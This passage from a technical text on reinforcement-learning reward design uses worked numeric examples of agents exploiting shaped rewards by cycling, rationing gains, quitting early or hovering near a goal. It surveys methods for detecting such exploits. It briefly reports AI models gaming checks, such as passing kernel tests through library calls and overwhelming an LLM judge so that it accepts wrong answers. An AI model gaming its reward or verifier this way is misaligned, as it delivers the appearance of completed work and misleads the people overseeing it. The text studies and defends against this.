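*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* points out that this fix works poorly when episodes can end in several ways and only some of them complete the task. In Kostrikov and colleagues' version, the state after the end contains only a marker that the episode is over, so it looks the same after a success and after a failure. The editing agent has the same problem if it can end an episode by repairing the program, submitting a broken one or triggering a stagnation cut-off. A designer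 who writes the reward by hand can give each ending its own value, so that abandoning the program earns less reward than continuing to work on it.

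## The three terms in one reward function

When a reward function combines a delta reward, a threshold bonus and a stagnation penalty, one term can still reward behaviour that another discourages. A small example, computed for this text, shows how.

An episode lasts 12 steps, without discounting. The metric m starts at 0.5 and cannot exceed 1.0. On each step the agent can raise m by 0.1 and earn 1, lower it by 0.1 and lose 1, hold it steady, or quit, which ends the episode at no charge. Reaching 0.8 from below earns a bonus of 2. The other rules come in three versions:

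- Version A pays the bonus at every upward crossing and charges 0.5 for each hold.
- Version B pays the bonus once and charges 0.5 for each hold.
- Version C pays the bonus once and does not charge for holds. Instead it charges 0.5 for any step on which neither that step nor the one before it set a new record. The first step is exempt.

| Policy | Final m | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb to 1.0, then hold | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
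| Climb to 0.8, drop back and recross four times, then rise to 0.9 | 0.9 | 14 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Climb to 1.0, then move between 1.0 and 0.9 | 1.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 4 |
| Gain 0.1 on every second step | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Climb to 1.0, then quit | 1.0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Climbing takes five steps and earns 7, including the bonus of 2. If the agent then holds for the other seven steps, it loses 3.5 under A and B. Under C it loses 3, because the first step after the last record is not penalized. Climbing and holding is not the best policy in any version, though it is probably what the designer had in mind.

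### What causes each exploit

In version A, the repeated bonus causes the oscillation around 0.8. Each round trip earns −1 + 1 + 2 = 2, and the agent has time for four of them. The penalty for holding makes oscillating more attractive, but even without it, oscillating would earn 14, against 7 for climbing and holding. Giving the bonus only once removes the exploit, as does subtracting 2 whenever m falls below 0.8.

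In version B, the penalty for holding makes the agent move back and forth. Moving from 1.0 to 0.9 and back earns nothing under a signed delta, but holding twice incurs a total penalty of 1. The agent has an odd number of steps left, so it makes three round trips and holds once. Version C removes the advantage of moving back and forth by penalizing the lack of a new record, which makes the penalty the same as for holding.

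In Version C, any record postpones the stagnation penalty, so the agent spreads out its gains. If it holds on the first step and sets its five records on steps 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, it incurs the penalty only on step 12. Giving the agent more penalty-free steps with each gain fixes this. If it starts with one free step and each gain of 0.1 adds two more, it has 11 free steps over the episode whether it climbs at once or slowly, and both policies earn 6.5.

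Quitting gives a higher total than holding because the agent avoids later penalties. Stopping at 1.0 is fine if the designer wants a finished program, but it is an exploit if the agent has to keep a room at a set temperature. Penalizing the agent for the steps it skips removes the advantage of quitting over holding. Under B, this lowers the total for quitting to 3.5, but moving up and down still earns 6.5, so that exploit needs a separate fix.

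Quitting also does harm when the last gain is uncertain. Suppose each attempt to move from 0.9 to 1.0 in version B succeeds with probability p, and a failed attempt counts as a hold. The expected reward of an attempt is p − 0.5(1 − p), which is negative when p is below one third. At p = 0.3, an agent that reaches 0.9 on the fourth step maximizes its expected reward by quitting there, even though eight attempts would get it to 1.0 in 94% of episodes.

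In this example, stopping the stagnation penalty once m reaches 1.0 removes the advantage of moving up and down, rationing and quitting. Under C, climbing and holding then earns 7, and no other policy earns more. But the designer has to know the highest value the metric can reach. An editing agent stuck at 95 passing tests might have found every possible repair, or might have missed five.

### How harmless terms fail together

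Two terms that each leave the agent's final result unchanged can make it worse when combined. Suppose the agent cannot quit, the signed delta is the same as before, and the designer considers adding a bonus of 0.7 each time the metric rises past 0.8, a penalty of 0.5 for each hold, or both. The table compares the best policy that finishes at 1.0 with the best one that finishes at 0.9.

| Added to the delta reward | Best return, finishing at 1.0 | Best return, finishing at 0.9 |
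|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 4 |
| Crossing bonus | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| Charge for holding | 4.5 | 4 |
| Both | 7.3 | 7.5 |

With either addition alone, the agent still finishes at 1.0. With both, it finishes at 0.9. Finishing at 1.0 earns one more point of delta reward but leaves time for only four crossings instead of five. It also requires one hold, because twelve moves without a hold always end an even number of tenths from the start. If b is the crossing bonus and c the charge, the lead of the better result is

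1 − b − c.

The bonus alone is safe below 1, and so is the charge alone, but their sum has to stay below 1 as well. (Safe here refers only to the final metric. With the crossing bonus alone, the agent already wastes time going back and forth on its way up.)

The same arithmetic applies to any number of terms because their returns add up. Each term that favours the worse policy reduces the better policy's lead. Testing terms separately may not reveal that they reverse the ranking together, as ten terms would if each removed 15% of the original lead.

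Potential-based terms do not reduce the best policy's lead over other policies. The sum of two such terms is also potential-based, with potential Φ₁ + Φ₂, so a designer can add as many as needed if each follows the rules for final states. A threshold bonus fits this form if the agent loses it when it falls below the threshold, but a stagnation penalty does not fit.

### Whether tuning the weights is enough

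Changing the weights can fix this in some cases. If the delta reward has weight a, the agent in the last table finishes at 1.0 whenever a is greater than b + c, so doubling the delta reward repairs the result. More generally, if the designer compares a fixed, finite list of policies and exactly one is best under the task reward, that policy will still have the highest total reward when the weights on the other terms are small enough.

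But when two policies earn the same task reward, even a small penalty or bonus can decide which earns more in total. Climbing and holding earns the same delta reward as climbing and then moving between 1.0 and 0.9. In version B, the moving policy is penalized for six fewer holds, so it earns 6c more for every positive c. In version C, spacing out the gains earns 5c more. With a bonus for every crossing, an agent that crosses four times before finishing at 1.0 always earns more than one that crosses once. Smaller weights shrink these differences, but only a weight of zero removes them.

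A very small weight can also stop an agent from learning, as happened in the maze with an invisible path, where the penalty for falls was weighted too lightly. Malegaonkar and colleagues report that the error in those agents' predictions of their own return approached zero, so the agents received little training signal.

Weights that work on one task may also fail on a larger version of it, as a study of algorithm configuration found.

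### Rewarding improvement and charging for effort

In *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to adjust a genetic algorithm while it ran. The genetic algorithm solves OneMax, the problem of finding a hidden string of n bits using only the number of correct bits in each guess. In each iteration, it makes about λ altered copies of its best string, then about λ combinations of the best copy with the original. The agent chooses λ based on how many bits are correct, aiming to find the string in as few guesses, or evaluations, as possible.

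The reward for an iteration is

r = Δf − E,

where Δf is the gain in correct bits and E is the number of evaluations, roughly 2λ. The formula thus joins a delta reward to a charge for effort. Without discounting, the rewards sum to the bits gained minus all the evaluations, so among runs that find the string, the one with the fewest evaluations after a given start gets the highest return. Nguyen and colleagues included Δf to distinguish between runs that hit a time limit before finding it.

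The agent nevertheless often drifted from a good early policy toward choosing λ = 1 in every state, and stayed there. This choice minimizes the penalty per iteration but requires many more iterations. Only 5% of the policies saved during training at n = 100, and none at n = 200 or n = 300, came close to the run time of a rule derived from theory.

Dividing the reward by n raised the share at n = 100 to 29%, but the share fell to 9% in the last quarter of training. Making the agent choose at random more often barely helped. Reward shifting, which adds the same constant to every reward, worked. The table gives the average number of evaluations needed by the best policies found in training, over ten runs per setting.

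| Reward or rule | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 | n = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δf − E | 271 | 644 | 1,409 | 2,500 |
| (Δf − E)/n | 255 | 584 | 1,364 | 2,078 |
| Δf − E + 1 | 283 | 681 | 1,579 | 2,581 |
| Δf − E − 1 | 250 | 568 | 1,315 | 2,112 |
| Δf − E − 3 | 252 | 542 | 1,195 | 1,944 |
| Δf − E − 5 | 250 | 552 | 1,134 | 1,835 |
| Rule from theory | 274 | 593 | 1,249 | 1,889 |
| Near-optimal rule | 246 | 531 | 1,122 | 1,725 |

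Subtracting a constant from the reward helped at every problem size, while adding a constant made results worse. The right constant depended on the size. A shift of −1 was the best of the three at n = 50, but at n = 300 it left the agent well behind the theoretical rule. Nguyen and colleagues therefore set the shift automatically, at −0.2 times the absolute value of the median reward during a random warm-up period. This beat the theoretical rule at all four sizes without separate tuning for each, though they note that a new kind of problem may need a different factor.

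Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) showed in *Exploit Reward Shifting in Value-Based Deep-RL* that shifting the reward by a constant is equivalent to changing the initial Q-values. A negative shift encourages exploration because it lowers the true values, so the initial estimates are too high by comparison and the agent tries more actions. With γ = 0.99, a shift of −3 at every step lowers the values by up to 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300.

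The shift also changes the task. OneMax episodes vary in length, so a shift of −3 acts as a penalty of 3 per step. For this reason, *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) limits the use of a common offset to tasks that never end. Nguyen and colleagues' proof that the shift preserves the best policy uses a constant potential and does not set it to zero at the end of an episode. The table therefore cannot separate the effect of more exploration from the effect of a per-step penalty that favours larger values of λ.

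Discounting makes the distinction important. Suppose one policy uses 2 evaluations per iteration for 340 iterations, and another uses 4 for 150. (These figures are invented, but about the right size for n = 100.) The slow policy needs 680 evaluations and the fast one 600. With a penalty of 1 per evaluation and γ = 0.99, the total discounted penalty is 193 for the slow policy and 311 for the fast one, because discounting shrinks the penalties for later iterations. An agent maximizing this reward therefore prefers the slow policy, even if it has explored thoroughly. A shift of −3 per iteration adds 290 to the slow policy's total and 234 to the fast one's, which roughly halves the difference.

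In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) tested discounting in a follow-up. With no discounting (γ = 1) and no shift, the best policies beat the theoretical rule at all four sizes, needing about 550 evaluations at n = 100 and 1,809 at n = 300. Part of the original failure therefore came from the discount factor, not the formula.

Using both repairs together was worse than using either one alone. The follow-up measured how far run times during training exceeded those of the theoretical rule, so lower is better. The results at n = 100 were as follows.

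| Reward | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Δf − E | 4.320 | 0.985 |
| Δf − E with an automatic shift | 0.343 | 4.263 |

A shift opens a gap between initial and true values. Without discounting, that gap is no longer limited to b/(1 − γ), which Nguyen and colleagues suspect destabilised training. Removing discounting also scaled less well than shifting the reward. At n = 2,000, the best policy trained without discounting or a shift used 7.19 evaluations per bit, compared with 6.82 for the theoretical rule and 6.66 for the shifted reward at γ = 0.99. PPO, another common learning algorithm, did poorly on all but the smallest problems, whatever the discount factor.

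### Combining progress with a success bonus

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, combine a corrected delta with a success bonus in a method called PRM4RL. A language model, GPT-4o, divides a robot task into subtasks and writes a function Φ that measures progress. The function adds the number of completed subtasks to a fraction for the current one. The reward for each step is

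γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + bonus if s′ counts as a success.

As with the flag count in the grid task, completing a subtask raises Φ, and undoing it (for instance, by dropping an object) lowers Φ.

Zhang and colleagues trained simulated robot arms on tasks such as opening a tap or moving an object to a target, with five training runs per method. On two of the hardest tasks, taking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, PRM4RL succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The other methods, which included the reward functions that experts had written for the simulators, succeeded less than 15% of the time.

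When Zhang and colleagues used Φ itself as the reward instead of its change, the success rate rose at first and then fell, while the total reward kept rising. This fits the earlier examples of agents that earn more by staying just short of a goal than by reaching it. A sample progress function in their paper, for picking up and placing an object, would have this effect. Φ approaches 3 as the object nears the target, then drops to 1 when the robot completes the task. A robot that receives Φ at every step would therefore earn almost three times as much per step by hovering near the target as by completing the task. Zhang and colleagues do not identify this as the cause, and the function is only one example.

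The drop also affects the corrected delta. If Φ drops from 2.9 to 1 when the robot succeeds and γ is 0.99, the step that completes the task earns 0.99 × 1 − 2.9 = −1.91 plus the bonus. Whether this discourages the robot depends on how the episode ends. Grześ's rule requires Φ to be zero at every true end, but Zhang and colleagues' proof uses a zero potential only in the undiscounted case, and neither their formula nor the sample function sets Φ to zero at the end.

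Suppose the learning algorithm treats both success and the time limit as true ends of the episode. With 10 steps left, a robot that hovers at 2.9 until time runs out has a return of −0.28 from that point, so finishing is better only if the bonus exceeds 1.63. Hovering with 450 steps left returns −2.87, so finishing is better with any bonus. The risk that hovering beats finishing is therefore greatest near the time limit. Setting Φ to zero at both endings would make any positive bonus sufficient. The high success rates suggest that not doing so had little effect in these tasks, perhaps because the bonus was large or the robots succeeded early.

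### Rewards that contain all three terms

Li, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *Learning to Orchestrate Evolutionary Search*, put all three terms and a fourth into one reward. Their agent controls a search for the lowest value of a function f, for instance the mismatch between a computer model of a building and measurements of the real one. In each generation of candidate solutions, the agent earns

λ₁·max(0, fall in the best f) + λ₂·diversity − λ₃·stall count + 1 if f is below the target.

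Diversity is the spread of the candidates, and the stall count is the number of consecutive generations without improvement. Reaching the target ends the episode.

Whether the agent can exploit the improvement term depends on the definition of "best". Li and colleagues define it in one place as the best value so far and in another as the best value in the current population. The term is a record reward under the first definition and a one-sided delta under the second. The second is risky because the agent chooses what share of the best candidates to keep, from 0% to 30%, and how often to replace new candidates with random ones. It could therefore discard its best solution and earn a reward for finding it again.

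The stall penalty grows with each generation that passes without an improvement, which strengthens the incentive to spread improvements out. Suppose the agent can make four improvements in 20 generations. Making them in the first four gives stall counts of 1 to 16, totaling 136. Making one every fifth generation keeps the count at 4 or below, totaling 40. The state that Li and colleagues list includes the latest improvement but not the stall count, so the agent cannot tell a short stall from a long one.

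The diversity term can also work against the target bonus, because reaching the target ends the episode and cuts off later diversity rewards. At γ = 0.99, a diversity reward of just over 0.01 per generation, continued indefinitely, is worth more than the bonus of 1. The stall penalty reduces the incentive to delay, so whether avoiding the target yields a higher return depends on the relative weights of the terms.

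Li and colleagues report no case of the agent exploiting the reward. Their agent reached the target on all five test functions with 50 variables, while each version restricted to one of its two search methods failed on at least one. These comparisons varied the search methods but not the reward, so they cannot show whether the four reward terms helped. On one function, the search usually succeeded before the agent had learned much.

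A stagnation penalty can become a net reward when a designer combines it with another term. *READY* (2026), a paper on discovering reward functions for optimisation algorithms, includes reward code with a component for managing stagnation. When the best solution fails to improve, this component subtracts a penalty but adds a term for how widely and evenly the candidates are spread. If the candidates span a range of 10 in each of 10 dimensions a tenth of the way through a run, the penalty is 0.07 and the added term is 0.90, so the component gives a reward of 0.83 for a generation without improvement. It gives zero when the search improves. A separate bonus for improvement may outweigh this, but the component on its own rewards stagnation, which its name suggests it should discourage. The variable for how long the search has been stuck instead measures how far the run has progressed.

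Other designs limit these interactions through the structure of the reward. *Reinforcement Learning applied to Optimization of LHC beams* (2026) describes an agent that adjusts a particle accelerator at CERN. The agent loses reward at every step short of the target settings, though less as it gets closer, so it cannot gain reward by moving back and forth across a threshold. Reaching the target adds 100 and ends the episode, while leaving the permitted range of settings subtracts 5. The designers still chose the thresholds and most of the reward values by trial and error.

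*Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) deals with an interaction between a bonus and a time penalty. The agent repeatedly tries to train a model to a low error. It earns the amount by which the error falls below a fixed reference of 10, plus a bonus of 5 and up to 3 more for reaching a target error of 3.28. It also loses reward for each second it uses, at a rate based on how much it typically earns per second.

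If the deduction for each second took the bonuses into account, reaching the target would increase it. An agent that always just reached the target would receive 6.72 per attempt without the bonus and 11.72 with it, so the deduction would rise by 74%. Longer attempts would then look worse, although the time was no more valuable. To avoid this, the designers calculate the deduction from the fall in error alone. The agent still receives the bonuses.

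## Detecting that a shaped reward is being exploited

To check for an exploit during training, a designer can separately record the shaped return, each shaping term's contribution to it, and the outcome without any shaping. If the return rises and the outcome does not, the individual terms show where the extra reward comes from. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) describes similar records in Eureka, a system in which a language model writes and improves reward functions. Eureka gives the model diagnostics for each component of the reward as well as the return.

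Here is what the records would contain for the 12-step example in the previous section.

| Behaviour | Version | Delta | Bonus | Penalty | Return | Final m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb to 1.0, then hold | A or B | 5 | 2 | −3.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Cross 0.8 five times | A | 4 | 10 | 0 | 14 | 0.9 |
| Climb, then move between 1.0 and 0.9 | B | 5 | 2 | −0.5 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Climb, then quit | B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 1.0 |
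| Climb to 1.0, then hold | C | 5 | 2 | −3 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Gain 0.1 on every second step | C | 5 | 2 | −0.5 | 6.5 | 1.0 |

Only the repeated crossings lower the final metric, and the bonus column shows the source of their extra reward. The other exploits still end with m at 1.0, so the designer sees the return rise and the penalty shrink while the outcome stays the same. To find the cause, the designer also needs to record how often m falls, when it peaks and how long the episode lasts. Moving back and forth makes m fall three times, rationing delays the peak from step 5 to step 10, and quitting ends the episode after 5 steps.

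As with hard-coded test answers, these records cannot reveal that the metric itself is wrong. *TritonRL* (2025) describes models that had to write custom programs for graphics chips but passed the tests by calling ready-made library modules instead. In training experiments for the agent benchmark *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its outputs, which overwhelmed the language model judging them and led it to accept wrong answers. Adding a style check stopped this.

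Designers can look for such errors by testing the metric directly. *Gaia2* altered known solutions in ways that should either preserve or destroy their correctness, then checked whether the verifier still classified them correctly. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends searching for wrongly accepted answers before training starts and comparing a permissive verifier with a stricter one. These tests can't reveal cycling, because an agent can exploit a one-sided delta even when the metric is perfectly accurate.

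### Automatic rules for generated rewards

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) turned the basic check into automatic rules. They had the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 write shaping functions for agents in 13 environments. Nine were MiniGrid puzzles, in which an agent might have to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The other four were robot simulations, two of reaching for targets and two of running or hopping. Some of the functions included milestone bonuses and stagnation penalties.

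One reward function for the DoorKey-8×8 puzzle gave the agent 0.02 for every forward step. The agent walked in circles collecting this reward and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time. Fifty forward steps added up to 1 point, and the agent could take them from the start of training without finding the key. Wang and colleagues call this problem reward flooding, meaning that continuous per-step rewards outweigh the reward for completing the task.

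To catch such failures, they trained an agent for a short probe run, 500 episodes in MiniGrid, and applied three rules:

- Possible exploit: the mean shaped return is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 0.2.
- Weak shaping: both figures are below 0.1.
- Plateau: after more than 1,000 episodes, success is between 0.1 and 0.7 and has improved by less than 0.05.

The language model then received its own code, the results, any warnings and a fixed list of common mistakes, and revised the function. It could make up to three revisions, stopping early if the probe reached 95% success. A new agent then trained on the final function for 3,000 episodes. The table gives average success rates over ten runs for six of the puzzles.

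| Puzzle | No shaping | One attempt | After refinement | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

On DoorKey-8×8, reward functions from a single attempt tended to work either almost always or almost never, with a standard deviation of 47.3 points. When Wang and colleagues trained agents with five random seeds on each of five reward functions, the choice of function accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success.

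Shaping made agents worse on LavaGap and FourRooms, even when people wrote the function. The exploit rule is poorly suited to detecting this harm. On LavaGap, a single attempt lowered the average success rate by 26 points but left it at almost twice the rule's cutoff. The designer also needs a run without shaping to tell whether shaping has made the outcome worse.

### How much the rules contributed

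Wang and colleagues' worked example suggests that the language model could repair a reward function without a warning. The model's first function for DoorKey-8×8 gave one-time bonuses of 0.2 for the key and 0.25 for opening the door, plus 0.01 for each step spent holding the key. Holding the key for 25 steps earned as much as opening the door. The probe agent succeeded in 29% of episodes, too high to trigger the exploit rule, and no other rule applied. The model removed the per-step bonus anyway, and the final function led to 99% success.

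That final function included a penalty after 60 steps without movement. The function stored the step counter internally, and the agent saw only a 7-by-7 view of the grid, so it could not observe the counter. In this case, that did not prevent it from learning.

Two further experiments separated the warnings from the rest of the feedback. When the model received only the numerical results, success was 68.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. Adding the fixed list of mistakes raised these figures to 87.6% and 70.7%. The full method, which also includes the warnings, reached 97.6% and 86.7%, but this last improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

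Wang and colleagues then gave the first attempt the same instructions and list of mistakes as the refined version. They compared the two versions on two puzzles with three language models, Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Refinement changed average success by between −5.6 and +15.7 points, but none of the six differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A rival method had the model write two functions, selected the one with better results, and then had the model write two revisions without warnings. An agent trained on the best function had higher average success on both puzzles for the same number of model calls and episodes, though these differences could also be due to chance.

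The exploit rule also appears to have raised false alarms, probably because it can't distinguish an exploit from partial progress. In a test with three seeds, removing the rule raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. One revision in the worked example raised the milestone bonuses to 0.5 each. With those bonuses, an agent that had learned to fetch the key and open the door, but not yet to reach the goal, would earn 1 point without succeeding and trigger the warning.

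Three seeds are weak evidence for this, however. Success on KeyCorridor was 71% with the plateau rule and 18% without it, although the rule could not have had any effect because it requires more than 1,000 episodes and the probes lasted 500. A difference of 53 points can therefore arise by chance in this test. For the same reason, the study did not test the one rule designed to detect an agent that has stopped improving, for example after collecting a threshold bonus.

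The false alarms are much clearer for the running and hopping robots. These tasks have no definition of success, so the recorded success rate was always zero, even when returns were around 2,000. The exploit rule therefore fired in every round, and the language model removed useful parts of the reward. Wang and colleagues replaced the exploit rule with rules triggered by falling or flat returns, which stopped the false alarms but did not reliably improve performance. On the hopping task, an agent without shaping earned a return of 882, compared with 525 for the original refinement method over the same total number of episodes.

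Wang and colleagues found no single return cutoff that suited both puzzles they examined. Raising the cutoff from 0.3 to 1.0 increased success on DoorKey-8×8 from 80% to 99% but lowered it on KeyCorridor from 74% to 48%, with at most five seeds per setting.

### Testing a reward before training

The simplest tests check only that the code works. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes tests that run a generated function and check the shape and type of its output. A function that gives a reward of 0.02 per forward step would pass these tests.

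*PROF* (Sun, Lyu et al., 2025) tests whether a reward function prefers good behaviour. It compares the return of an expert's run with the returns of other recorded runs and of copies of the expert's run with random errors added. The function's score is the average of the share of recorded runs that do not outscore the expert, within a small tolerance, and the share of noisy copies that score lower. The test requires no training, but random errors rarely resemble a deliberate cycle. The noisy copies are also as long as the original, so they never show an agent quitting early.

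Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compare the reward's ranking of runs with a person's ranking. Their score is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where P is the number of pairs that both rank in the same order and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X counts pairs tied only under the reward, and Y counts pairs tied only for the person. The score ranges from −1 to 1.

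The result depends heavily on which runs the person sees. Take version A of the 12-step example. Suppose the designer ranks climbing to 1.0 and holding first, climbing to 0.9 and holding second, and never moving last. The reward gives these runs 3.5, 2 and −6, so its score is a perfect 1. Now suppose the designer instead compares climbing and holding with each of the four exploits and prefers it every time. The reward ranks three pairs the other way and ties the fourth, which gives

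−3 / √(4 × 3) = −0.87.

Muslimani and colleagues recommend including qualitatively different behaviours, which they generate by partially training agents on different rewards. In a study, 11 practitioners chose the better of two reward functions 65% of the time when they saw only the functions and 93% of the time when they also saw the score. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure, so it had none of the mistakes a person might make.

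### Testing rewards on a partly trained agent

*RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares candidate rewards by copying a partly trained agent, training each copy briefly on a different reward, and scoring all the copies on the same task metric. Because every copy starts from the same point, differences in earlier training cannot affect the comparison.

The ranking can be unreliable when the agent is still weak. Wu and colleagues tested a simulated robot arm learning to open a cabinet, at four stages of training and with four trial lengths. They counted a comparison as informative if the same reward won at least 75% of repeated trials by a clear margin. No comparisons met this standard at the first stage, two did at the second, three at the third and none at the last, so a more experienced agent does not guarantee a reliable ranking.

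The arm did best when it trained briefly on a reward with frequent feedback and then switched to one close to the task. Its success score peaked at 0.389 on average and finished at 0.163, compared with 0.215 and 0.022 when it used the task-like reward throughout. Switching after twice as long gave 0.233 and 0.089. With eight runs per method and large differences between runs, the advantage in peak score over the task-like reward could be chance (p = 0.305). Because the score also fell steeply under the task-like reward, a falling score alone is not enough to identify an exploit. Unstable training can also cause a drop, and checking whether the shaped return rose at the same time helps distinguish the two.

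### Removing shaping as the agent improves

A designer can also reduce the shaping reward gradually. In *AtomicRL*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) lower the weight on the progress reward linearly while training robots on long manipulation tasks. They do this because they found that frequent progress rewards helped weak agents most, and they argue that later in training these rewards can dilute the signal for finishing the task and encourage local gains.

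Success was 89.0% with a constant progress reward and 89.6% with a declining one, a difference of three trials out of 500. A smaller fixed reward for completing each subtask gave 89.4%.

When the shaping reward is reduced gradually, an exploit can keep increasing the agent's total reward for most of training. Suppose an exploit adds 40 points of shaping reward at full weight and loses 1 point of task reward. It increases total reward until the shaping weight falls to 1/40, so under a linear schedule, abandoning it gives a higher total reward only in the last 2.5% of the reduction. The designer should therefore continue training for some time after the shaping reward reaches zero.

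Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, adjust the balance according to performance instead of time. Their method, HEPO, trains one policy on the shaping reward alone and another on both rewards. If J is the task return and H the shaping return, the second policy maximises

J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H),

where π_H is the policy trained on shaping alone. When the second policy falls behind on the task, the method gives the task reward more weight, and when it pulls ahead, that extra weight shrinks.

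On the cabinet task, HEPO was trained with shaping rewards that 12 graduate students wrote in a short time. Leaving out the best and worst quarters of runs, it averaged 0.94, on a scale where 1 matches the benchmark's own carefully tuned reward. Training on the students' rewards alone scored 0.44. Two of these rewards had a sign error and rewarded the robot for moving away from the cabinet. It is unclear how much of HEPO's lead came from the constraint, because Lee and colleagues do not report results for simply adding the task reward to the students' functions. Using the functions as potentials, which guarantees that the best policy stays the same, scored 0.00.

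The constraint gives little protection if the policy trained on the shaping reward alone exploits that reward. In the boat race, a policy that only circled in the lagoon would never finish, so any other policy would do at least as well on the task. The extra weight on the task reward would then shrink to zero, leaving the ordinary sum of the two rewards.

### Which exploits each method can find

The table applies each method to the exploits in the previous section. These are deductions from how the methods work, not test results.

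| Method | Cycling or repeated crossing | Rationing | Quitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate records | Yes, and the terms show which one pays | Only with the timing of gains | Only with episode length |
| Exploit rule | Only if success is below 20% | No, if the agent still succeeds | Rarely, because the return is low |
| Ranking sample runs | Only if a sample run does it | Only if a sample run does it | Only if a sample run does it |
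| Short trials from a shared starting point | Only if it appears in time and lowers the metric | Only if it lowers the metric | Only if it appears in time and lowers the metric |
| Phasing out shaping | Removes the reward, but harmless cycles may continue | Removes the reason to delay | The agent may not recover |
| HEPO's constraint | Only if the task return falls below that of shaping alone | No, if the task return is unchanged | Only if the task return falls below that of shaping alone |

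Quitting can also trigger the wrong warning. An agent that quits and takes a penalty of 0.5 has a return of −0.5 and no successes, so Wang and colleagues' rules would classify the shaping as too weak. If the designer then increased the penalty for each step, quitting would become even more attractive.

Removing the step penalty makes the goal worth pursuing again, but an agent that leaves immediately never reaches the goal and so cannot learn this. Before phasing out shaping, the designer should check that the agent already completes the task regularly.
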